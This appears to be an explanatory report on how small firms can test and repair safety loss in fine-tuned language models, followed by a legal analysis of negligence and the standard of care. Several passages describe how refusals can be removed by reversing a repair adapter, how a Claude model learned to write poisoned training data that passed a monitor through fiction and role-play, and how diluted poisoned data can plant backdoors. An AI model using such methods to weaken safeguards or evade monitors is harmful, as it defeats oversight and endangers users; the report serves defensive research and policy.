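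The company could start with the 15 public benchmarks that Han and Takahashi used. These include HarmBench and AdvBench for harmful requests, CyberSecEval for help with cyberattacks, and FalseReject for over-refusal. Han and Takahashi also wrote software to run them under the same conditions, but plan to release it only after a conference or journal accepts their paper. Until then, the company would have to combine the benchmarks itself.

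Most of these questions take a single turn, while real users rephrase, insist and change the subject. Automated auditing agents try to imitate this. Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025, uses AI agents to invent situations and hold conversations with the model under test, and another model scores the transcripts. Petri 2.0 followed in January 2026 with 70 new scenarios and changes that make it harder for a model to notice it is being tested. Bloom, released in December 2025, builds a set of tests for any behaviour the user describes. The company could use it to check whether the assistant gives medical advice to people booking sick leave, which no standard benchmark covers.

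Some newer tools help find hidden behaviour in models. In March 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with deliberately hidden behaviours that researchers can use to test their auditing methods. In April, it introduced introspection adapters, which train a model to report what it learned during fine-tuning. These are research tools, and a small firm would have little use for them yet.

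Petri's scores depend on the scenarios and the judging model, so a firm should audit both the original model and its fine-tuned version and compare the results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* warns that evaluations like Petri are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

### Repairing the finished model

When a test shows that a model has become less safe, the firm can retrain it or try to repair its existing weights. Most repair methods are attempts to find the changes that safety training made and restore some of them.

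To repair a fine-tuned model, RESTA's user makes a deliberately unsafe copy of the original model, subtracts the copy's weights from the original's, and adds part of the difference to the fine-tuned model. SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal activity each time it writes an answer, without changing the weights. Antidote finds the weights that contribute most to harmful answers and sets them to zero. Safety at One Shot (2026), one of the newer methods Han and Takahashi list, briefly fine-tunes the damaged model on a single safety example.

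Han and Takahashi's own method, the Safety Direction Adapter, dates from November 2026. It works in three steps:

1. Run about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts through the original safety-trained model. In each layer, record the model's internal state just before it starts its answer. Subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a "safety direction", v, for each layer.
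2. For certain weight matrices W in that layer, calculate a small correction, λv(vᵀW), and save all the corrections as an adapter.
3. Load the adapter on top of any fine-tuned version of the same original model.

The term vᵀW measures how much of the matrix's output lies along the safety direction, and the correction increases that part by the fraction λ. With λ at 0.2, an output of 5 along the safety direction becomes about 6, while the part at right angles to it stays the same. The first step takes one or two minutes on a single older GPU for models with 1 or 2 billion parameters. Developers don't have to repeat it for each fine-tune, so one adapter could work for every derivative of a model.

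The table shows the average change in points after Han and Takahashi added the adapter. Positive numbers are improvements, so a negative number under over-refusal means the models refused more harmless requests.

| Fine-tunes of | Harmful requests | Help with cyberattacks | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
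| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

Fine-tuning had lowered the small Llama models' safety scores on harmful requests by an average of 4.9 points, and the adapter raised them by 8.5, which left the models safer than Meta's original. But the adapter also raised the original model's score, even though that model had lost nothing. It therefore seems to make any model in the family more cautious, and may not have restored what fine-tuning removed.

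The main problem with the small Qwen models was over-refusal, and the adapter made that slightly worse. Of the six versions of the method Han and Takahashi tried, the one closest to earlier research improved the Qwen models' scores by 12.2 points on harmful requests and 26.8 on cyberattacks, but worsened them by 21.8 points on over-refusal and 12.8 on general ability.

For the office assistant, the third row matters most because it covers models of the same size. Safety scores are noisy, so a gain of 1.3 points doesn't mean much. The models also refused more harmless requests.

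Despite the averages, three of the eight small Llama models got worse overall by between 1 and 2 points, including those for writing code and assessing cyber threats. Han and Takahashi then replaced the harmless prompts in the first step with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset and tried again on two models that had responded badly. Both improved overall and refused fewer harmless requests than before the repair, although one gained less safety than with the first adapter. Two models are too few to show that the change works in general.

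### How the repair methods compare

Han and Takahashi also tested RESTA and SafetyLock on the same eight Llama models.

| Method | Harmful requests | Help with cyberattacks | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

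SafetyLock did much better in its designers' own tests, where it reduced harmful answers from about 60% to under 1% on models they had trained on toxic data. Han and Takahashi tested it on fine-tunes that other people had uploaded, which are closer to what a small firm would have. They also kept SafetyLock at one fixed strength, and a lower strength might have caused less over-refusal. For an office assistant that rarely gets a harmful request, RESTA looks like the best of the three, since employees would notice extra refusals every day.

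Han and Takahashi don't claim that the adapter fully restores a model, works across model families, or resists prompts written specifically to defeat it. They took the prompts for scoring and for finding the safety direction from the same 15 benchmarks, although no prompt served both purposes, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of request. They treat the results as a guide to whether safety improved, not by how much. Using a single judging model instead of a majority of three could turn a measured gain in safety into a loss.

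Some gains also disappear when someone reads the answers. In one case, the judges recorded that a repaired model had started to refuse, but its answers before and after the repair began almost identically, and both described how malware authors might work. For anything high-risk, Han and Takahashi say the user must test the model with and without the adapter before releasing it.

### AI agents that design repairs

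AI agents can now search for repairs themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, social bias and carrying out disguised harmful requests. Five agents read the earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and shared their results. A separate program scored the models so that the agents never saw the test questions, and it rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general ability.

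The best method for each problem also improved results on a test the agents hadn't worked on, and it outperformed the untreated model in almost all the Petri audits. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A small firm that keeps adjusting its model until it passes one test may likewise get a model that does well on little besides that test.

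Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and around 150 half-hour attempts would add $225, assuming $3 per GPU-hour. The total, $1,185 before scoring costs, is about what they paid a human researcher for eight hours. The agents' methods beat the best human ideas on all seven problems where the researchers could compare the two, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

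Anthropic has published the software for others to use on their own models. But Chen and colleagues started with models as their developers had released them, so they didn't test whether the agents can repair a derivative without impairing what its owner trained it to do. A company whose derivative answers questions about leave and train fares would have to add a test of those questions to the requirements.

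### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that reads each question, each answer or both, and blocks the harmful ones. It works even if fine-tuning has badly damaged the main model. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that experts had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its guard models without finding a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets round the safeguards on nearly any topic. Anthropic runs those guards on its own servers, but if it published its assistant's weights, people could run the assistant without any guard.

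The guard costs little to run. If the assistant gets 10,000 questions a month and the guard reads 1,000 tokens for each, the monthly cost is $3 for 10 million tokens, at an assumed $0.30 per million.

Wrongly blocked questions are the bigger problem. If employees asked one harmful question a month and the damaged assistant complied with 15% of such questions, it would give nearly two harmful answers a year. A guard that caught 90% of them would prevent about 1.6. If it also blocked 1% of harmless questions, employees would get about 1,200 unnecessary refusals a year. The company could set the guard to block only a few serious categories, such as weapons and suicide. A public chatbot would get far more harmful requests, so the same guard would be easier to justify there.

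### A bill for the office assistant

Suppose the four-person company runs Han and Takahashi's full set of 12,538 prompts on both the original model and its own assistant, finds a loss of safety, makes one repair and tests again. The bill below assumes that:

- a rented GPU costs $3 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second;
- an answer averages 400 tokens;
- three judging models each read 1,000 tokens per answer, at $0.30 per million tokens;
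- a member of staff costs $60 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from both models | 25,076 answers × 400 tokens ÷ 2,000 a second = 1.4 hours, rounded up to 2 | $6.00 |
| Judging those answers | 25,076 × 3 judges × 1,000 tokens = 75.2 million tokens | $22.57 |
| One repair | 1 GPU-hour, including set-up | $3.00 |
| Answers from the repaired model | 12,538 × 400 tokens ÷ 2,000 a second = 0.7 hours, rounded up to 1 | $3.00 |
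| Judging those answers | 12,538 × 3 × 1,000 = 37.6 million tokens | $11.28 |
| Computing in total | | $45.85 |
| Staff time | 8 hours to set up, 5 to read 300 answers, 3 to decide and write up | $960.00 |
| Total | | $1,005.85 |

The computing costs about three times as much as the original training job, but staff time makes up 95% of the bill. If GPUs and judging models cost three times as much as assumed, the total would rise by only $92. Cutting the number of prompts would save very little, so the company might as well run them all. But it should judge the repair only on the roughly 5,000 prompts that it didn't use to find the safety direction.

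Later tests would cost less because the scripts would already be working. Testing the company's next model might take half a day of staff time and cost about $286 in total. If the company had to hire someone to do the work at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, the first test would cost about $2,446.

These figures cover refusals, cyberattacks and general ability. They don't cover testing whether the assistant answers train fare questions correctly, which the company has to do anyway, or whether a version for recruitment ranks applicants fairly.

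### What the tools miss

Nearly all the prompts in Han and Takahashi's 15 benchmarks are in English. They cite earlier research in which models behaved unsafely in other languages after narrow fine-tuning, so a Portuguese company could get a good score for an assistant that misbehaves in Portuguese. The company could have a few hundred prompts translated and pay a native speaker to check the answers, but it would also have to test the original model on those prompts for comparison. None of the benchmarks tests advice about sick leave or any other part of the assistant's job.

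The tools also offer little protection against someone who wants a harmful model. That person can skip the tests, remove the repair adapter or train the refusals away again. They can even reverse the adapter's sign, which makes it weaken refusals instead of strengthening them. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to review the risk of misuse before they release their adapters, which will make it harder for small firms to get a ready-made repair.

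Harmful training data can also pass screening. The harmless-looking examples that Wang, Hu and colleagues wrote passed a content classifier, and mixing them with ordinary data only partly reduced the damage. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. They let the Claude model practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

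A company training on its own helpdesk emails is unlikely to face an opponent like that, but it takes a greater risk if it downloads a stranger's dataset. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports that harmful data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor (bad behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue) once someone adds clean data that lacks the cue. The experiments used small models and datasets built for the purpose. If this also happens in practice, a firm can't rely on checking each dataset separately, and testing the finished model would help only if one of the test prompts contained the cue.

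### Which tools need an expert

The table assumes a competent programmer who has never worked on AI safety.

| Tool | What the work involves | Can the programmer do it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter for training data | Send each example to an existing filter | Yes |
| Mixing in safety examples | Add a public set of examples and retrain | Yes, with some trial and error over how many |
| Public benchmarks | Rent a GPU, run the scripts and read some answers | Yes, in a day or two |
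| Petri and Bloom | Install free software and pay for the AI models it uses | Yes, though unusual results may need an expert to interpret |
| Guard model | Run a second model and choose what it blocks | Yes |
| GradShield, Safe LoRA and Lisa | Change the training code and choose technical settings | Probably not |
| Sample-level risk scores | Train a safe and a harmful reference model | No |
| RESTA, SafetyLock, Antidote and the Safety Direction Adapter | Build or find a repair that fits the model, then choose its strength | Not reliably, unless someone publishes a tested adapter for that model |
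| AI agents that design repairs | Choose several good tests and supervise days of experiments | No |

A small company can therefore find a large loss of safety more easily than it can repair one. It doesn't always need to repair the model, because training is cheap enough to start again. The company could return to the original developer's safety-trained model, remove the emails that a filter flags, add 1,000 safety examples, lower the learning rate and train a new adapter for $14.76. Testing the new version would cost another $14.28 in computing. If that version also failed, the company could stop fine-tuning and give the original model the leave policy to read with each question. The answers might sound less like the company's emails, but the model would keep its original safety training.

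## Whether cheap tools raise the standard of care

If the four-person company can test its model for less than $1,000 but doesn't, a court may one day ask why. The standard of care is what the law expects a reasonable person in a given position to do to avoid harming others. It can rise without new legislation when a useful precaution becomes cheap. An injured person can sue and argue that the firm should have taken the precaution, and a judge or jury decides whether a reasonable firm would have. American courts developed much of this reasoning in cases about tugboats, a barge and an eye test.

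### Radios on tugboats

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage, the Delaware Breakwater, in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and two barges sank. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Breakwater, some because their masters had heard the radio forecast. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* carried only their masters' private radios, which didn't work.

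Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, and most left crews to provide their own. Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York still held the tugs liable in a 1932 opinion, which Whitney abridges for economics students in *The T.J. Hooper*. A suitable set cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and gave the barges a great deal of protection. A whole industry, Hand wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive.

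The same reasoning would apply to a fine-tuner who skipped a safety test because most others do. That would be a poor defence, even though only about 11% of the model cards in Han and Takahashi's audit documented anything about safety. But unlike a ship's master who hears a storm warning, a small company that gets a bad safety score may not know what to do about it.

### The cost-and-risk formula

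Hand turned this reasoning into a formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, two men from the tug *Carroll* adjusted the mooring lines of some barges at a Manhattan pier. The lines failed and six barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. The *Anna C*'s attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose, so nobody knew it was leaking. It sank with its cargo of flour, although nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat.

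Was the barge's owner careless to leave her unattended? Hand reviewed earlier cases going back a century and found no general rule, since the danger depends on the place, the weather and the traffic. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is careless if it omits a precaution when:

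B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula, and his ruling was narrow. He held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had a good excuse for his absence. He left open whether someone had to be aboard at night and suggested that custom might decide that. The owner and the two companies responsible for the tug's work each bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

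Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is fairer to compare a precaution's cost with the harm it prevents than with all the harm at risk. If testing lowers the chance of a $1 million loss from 1% to 0.4%, it is worth up to $6,000.

### The eye test in Helling v. Carey

Barbara Helling first saw her eye doctors in 1959 for short-sightedness. From 1963 she returned repeatedly with problems they blamed on her contact lenses. In October 1968, one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision.

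In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent as a matter of law for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma. Experts on both sides had agreed that eye doctors didn't routinely test patients that young, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease, and the jury had found for the doctors. The court reversed because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The ruling went further than the tugboat case, in which some vessels already had working radios. Justice Utter agreed with the outcome but thought it illogical to call the doctors careless when they had followed their profession's standards. He thought the court was coming close to strict liability, or liability without fault, because a doctor could have prevented the harm with a simple test.

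Critics replied that the court had misunderstood the eye-pressure test. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession*, pointed out that the test could scratch the cornea, and that some people with high pressure don't have glaucoma while some with normal pressure do. Doctors also have many other cheap tests, such as blood counts, urine tests and electrocardiograms. If a 1-in-25,000 risk were enough to make one cheap test compulsory, doctors might have to order them all to protect themselves from lawsuits.

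Later evidence supports the critics. *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening* (1981) reported that only about one in ten people with raised eye pressure had glaucoma. *Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma* (2022), a review by the USPSTF, an American panel of experts on preventive medicine, reported that the pressure test detects about 48% of cases and correctly clears about 94% of people without the disease. If those figures hold for people under 40, testing a million of them would find 19 of the 40 cases and raise about 60,000 false alarms. At an assumed $10 per test, each case found would cost about $520,000, not including the cost of investigating the false alarms. The panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening, even for people over 40.

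The court could still have been right about Helling, who had kept returning with eye trouble. But it focused on one patient whom the test would have helped and gave little weight to the thousands it wouldn't. A judge deciding a case about a fine-tuned model would be tempted to do the same, since the case would involve only a model that had hurt someone.

In 1975, Washington's legislature passed a law meant to undo the decision. The law required patients to prove that a doctor lacked the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the state's supreme court held that this wording had not abolished the rule, because doctors may possess skills they don't normally use.

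Other states have also become less willing to let doctors set their own standard. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) reports that nearly half have dropped custom as the legal test and many others ignore it in practice. Under the American Law Institute's new standard, which courts don't have to adopt, care is reasonable if similar clinicians regard it as competent, and juries can sometimes override common practice. Peters argues that following custom protects outdated methods. For example, fifteen years after a major study showed the benefits of strict glucose control, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year.

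Small fine-tuners have a weaker claim than doctors to set their own standard of care, because they have no licence, required training or professional body. A court would probably treat them like the tug owners.

### "State of the art" in European law

European law often includes the same idea. In the GDPR, "the state of the art" corresponds roughly to the available precautions, "the cost of implementation" to Hand's B, and the likelihood and severity of harm to P and L. A regulator can apply the test before anyone is hurt, which an American negligence court normally can't.

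The required precautions change as technology changes. In its guidelines on data protection by design, the EDPB calls the state of the art a "dynamic concept" that firms must keep reassessing. A company that chose a reasonable test in 2026 could therefore fall short in 2029 if it still relies on that test.

It isn't always clear how new a tool can be and still count toward the standard of care. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three levels in a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The table applies them to fine-tuning.

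| Level | What it means | Possible example for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners already do | Starting from the safety-trained version of a model |
| State of the art | The most advanced methods in practical use, even if most firms haven't adopted them | Running public benchmarks before and after fine-tuning |
| State of science and technology | The latest research, even if nobody can yet apply it routinely | Han and Takahashi's repair adapter |

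The GDPR's wording suggests the middle level. Article 8 of the AI Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which may be closer to the first level. The development-risk defence in product liability law uses the third level, though it concerns whether anyone could have discovered a defect rather than which tools a firm should have used.

The AI Act treats cost differently from the GDPR. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the provider of a high-risk system must design out risks "as far as technically feasible", and the clause doesn't mention cost. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or better information, so providers have some room to argue about expense. A new repair method, even an expensive one, could therefore raise the standard for a recruitment tool by making a repair possible. The Act also requires the Commission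 to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. If regulators came to rely on particular benchmarks, those could largely determine what counts as the state of the art.

### The formula applied to the company

Most of the numbers needed for Hand's formula are unknown, so the ones here are only illustrative. A full test, one repair and a retest would cost the company about $1,000. If the repair and retest take up four of the 16 hours of staff time, the first test costs about $750 and the rest about $250. Suppose also that:

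- there is a 20% chance that fine-tuning has seriously damaged the model;
- the test catches 80% of damaged models;
- a repair works 60% of the time, and the retest shows whether it did;
- the fine-tuned model is worth $5,000 a year more to the company than the original model;
- a serious accident costs $1 million.

The risk depends on how the model is used. Suppose a damaged model has a 0.1% chance of causing such an accident in a year if employees ask only about leave and train fares, 1% if they often mention medicines when booking sick leave, and 10% if the company sells the model as a source of medical advice. With a 20% chance of damage and $1 million in harm per accident, the expected harm from damage is $200, $2,000 or $20,000 a year.

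The table compares four policies over the first year.

| What the company does | Expected cost | Harm prevented: leave and fares | Harm prevented: sick leave | Harm prevented: medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then releases the model whatever the result | $750 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Tests, and returns to the original model after a bad result | $1,550 | $160 | $1,600 | $16,000 |
| Tests and repairs, then releases the model even if the repair fails | $790 | $96 | $960 | $9,600 |
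| Tests and repairs, and returns to the original model if the repair fails | $1,110 | $160 | $1,600 | $16,000 |

Testing prevents harm only if the company acts on the result. In this example, returning to the original model prevents as much harm as trying a repair first, so a repair tool mainly benefits the company, which can keep a useful product more often.

None of the policies is worth its cost for leave and train fares, but any policy that acts on the test result is easily worth it for medical advice. The sick-leave assistant is a closer case. If the company tests, repairs and releases the model regardless, the repair must work at least 49% of the time to justify the cost, compared with 5% for medical advice. Under the most cautious policy, the test must catch nearly half of damaged sick-leave models to be worthwhile.

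The assumed chance that fine-tuning does serious damage matters even more. If it is 2% instead of 20%, the cautious policy costs about $790 and prevents only $160 of harm from the sick-leave assistant. The studies of ordinary fine-tuning don't show which figure is closer to the truth. The calculation also leaves out undamaged models that fail the test by chance and the inconvenience of extra refusals after a repair, both of which make testing less worthwhile.

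Hand's formula includes the full $1 million even if the company could never pay it. A court can therefore call the company careless for skipping a test that made no financial sense for it, and the injured person may still get little money.

### Price and difficulty

A cheap tool may still be hard to use. The company's computing costs less than $50, but someone has to set up the test and interpret the result. The formula can include this work as part of B. If the company hired a specialist at $150 an hour, the cautious policy would cost about $2,250 instead of $1,110. That is too much for the sick-leave assistant but well worth it for medical advice.

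Negligence law usually doesn't lower its standard for beginners, so a company couldn't excuse a mistake by saying it had never tested a model before. This seems harsh for a hobbyist but reasonable for a firm that sells medical advice, because a firm shouldn't sell such a product if it can't test it or pay someone else to.

### False assurance

Passing a test can also make people less careful. More than half of people with glaucoma would pass the eye-pressure test, and those who pass might ignore early symptoms. Similarly, a client who sees a good average safety score might stop checking a model's answers, even if its maker had deliberately removed its refusals, as the maker of the model in Han and Takahashi's audit had.

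In the sick-leave example, the test misses a fifth of damaged models, which leaves $400 of expected harm. If clients checked less carefully after a pass and this doubled the harm from the missed models, the net benefit of testing would fall from $1,600 to $1,200. The test would still be worth its cost, and the benefit would disappear only if less careful checking made the missed models five times as harmful. A list of what the test didn't cover would help clients more than a "safe" badge.

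Even a test that looks harmless can have unexpected effects. The USPSTF describes a trial in which frail elderly people who had vision screening had 57% more falls than those who didn't, for unknown reasons. Similarly, a safety test might lead a nervous company to add so many refusals that employees stop using the assistant and ask an unrestricted chatbot instead.

### Rules that name a tool

In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the US Supreme Court tried to set a fixed standard of care for drivers at railway crossings. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who couldn't be sure whether a train was near must stop and look, and might have to get out of the car. Peizer recounts that seven years later Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the same court, found that getting out could be futile and even dangerous. Cardozo warned against fixed rules of conduct where there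 is "no background of experience out of which the standards have emerged".

Researchers have even less experience with repairing fine-tuned models. A law making SafetyLock compulsory based on its designers' tests would have seemed sensible until Han and Takahashi found how much over-refusal the tool caused. Lawmakers could avoid this kind of mistake by requiring developers to compare the fine-tuned model with the original, and leaving the choice of tools to guidance that expires after a year unless the regulator renews it.

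### Influence over the standard

Companies that sell safety tools would benefit if the law required their use. Peters cites studies showing that doctors who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order its services far more often than those who don't. A company that sells guard models may likewise believe that every office assistant needs one.

Large developers could also raise the standard by example. In the tugboat case, the fact that others had already chosen to carry radios counted against the owner. If Google and Microsoft tested every fine-tuned model for a month, an injured person could argue that a small firm should have done the same. Hand's formula limits this argument, because a month of testing might cost a small firm $10,000 and prevent only slightly more harm than a two-day test. But a jury may find a famous company's practice more persuasive than a calculation. Regulators could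 reduce both kinds of influence by recognising only tools that an independent team has tested and ensuring that at least one is free.

### Who should run the tool

Unlike a tug's radio, which has to be on board, a model test can run anywhere, including at a hub or fine-tuning service. If one of these tested the office assistant for $5, testing and repairing it would cost an expected $45 and prevent $96 of harm, even if the assistant answered only questions about leave and train fares. The same precaution costs $790 when the company has to run the test itself. For low-risk models, then, cheap automated testing is a better argument for a duty on hubs and services than for one on small fine-tuners.

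Some models never reach a hub or a fine-tuning service, so someone else's duty to test can't always replace the company's own. The law can also hold more than one party responsible. In the *Anna C* case, three companies shared the loss from the sinking, two because their men had checked the mooring lines badly and one because its attendant was away. A court could likewise divide a loss among an original developer that shipped fragile safeguards, a fine-tuning service that skipped a $5 test and a small firm that ignored a warning.

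### Ways to write the duty

Lawmakers could use these tools in at least four ways.

| Approach | What the company has to do | When it knows it has done enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of reasonable care | Whatever a court later considers reasonable | Perhaps only after a lawsuit | Uncertainty |
| Required before-and-after test | Test both models, keep the results and act on any serious loss | Before release | Harmless models cost as much to test as dangerous ones |
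| Protection from liability | Nothing, but it gains protection if it runs a named test | Before release | It may do nothing beyond the named test |
| Publicly funded testing | Submit its model to a public service | When the results arrive | Delays and public expense |

American negligence law already imposes a general duty of care that can adjust to every use and every new tool. But a small company might have to pay a lawyer more to find out whether it needs to run a test than the test itself would cost.

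A legal requirement to run a specific test is easier to follow and enforce than a general standard of care. But if the requirement applied to every fine-tuned model, companies would spend hundreds of dollars each testing low-risk assistants, such as those that answer questions about train fares. Limiting it to higher-risk uses such as medical advice would avoid much of that waste, but lawmakers would have to list those uses and keep the list up to date.

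Protection from liability would give companies a reason to test without forcing them to, but they might run one test and do nothing else. A company might pass a refusal benchmark and then ignore a customer's complaint that its model recommends overdoses. Traditional malpractice law offers a compromise. As Peizer explains, courts presumed that a doctor who followed professional practice had taken enough care, but a patient could overcome that presumption by showing that experts considered the practice inadequate or that the mistake was obvious even to a layperson. A fine-tuner who ran the named test could get the same kind of presumption. The quality of the test would still matter, as it does for the clinical guidelines accepted under the American Law Institute's new standard.

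Public testing would help firms that lack the skill or money to test their own models. A public service could test every new language model on Hugging Face for about what it would cost the hub to do so, and could also test unpublished models in confidence. This would raise the standard of care too, because a company would find it hard to explain why it had refused a free test. But taxpayers would pay part of the cost of commercial products, and a company waiting weeks for its results might release the model anyway.

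### When guidance should become an obligation

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and being ready to add targeted obligations later. The formula can help identify what evidence would justify that change. The estimates here use the same illustrative costs and success rates, and assume the cautious policy of repairing a damaged model or returning to the original. A required test would be worthwhile for medical advice if fine-tuning seriously damaged about 1% of models, and for the sick-leave assistant if it seriously damaged about 12%. For leave and train fares, a $750 test wouldn't be worthwhile even if fine-tuning damaged every model.

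A study of a few hundred randomly chosen fine-tunes could show whether the rate of damage is closer to 1% or 12% for a given kind of use. Regulators would also need better evidence of harm, perhaps from a confidential system for reporting incidents, because even if models often lose their refusals, this matters little if nobody acts on the answers.

They would then need to know whether ordinary developers can use the tools. If most small firms in a trial caught at least 80% of the damaged models within two days and rarely flagged an undamaged one, a duty to test would be realistic. A duty to repair would need more evidence, including independent trials on models that strangers had fine-tuned, with over-refusal measured as carefully as safety.

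Finally, regulators should find out whether guidance alone is enough. If 90% of firms selling medical models began testing voluntarily within a year, a law would do little more than reach the rest. If only 10% did, despite a free test and clear instructions, the case for making testing compulsory would be much stronger.
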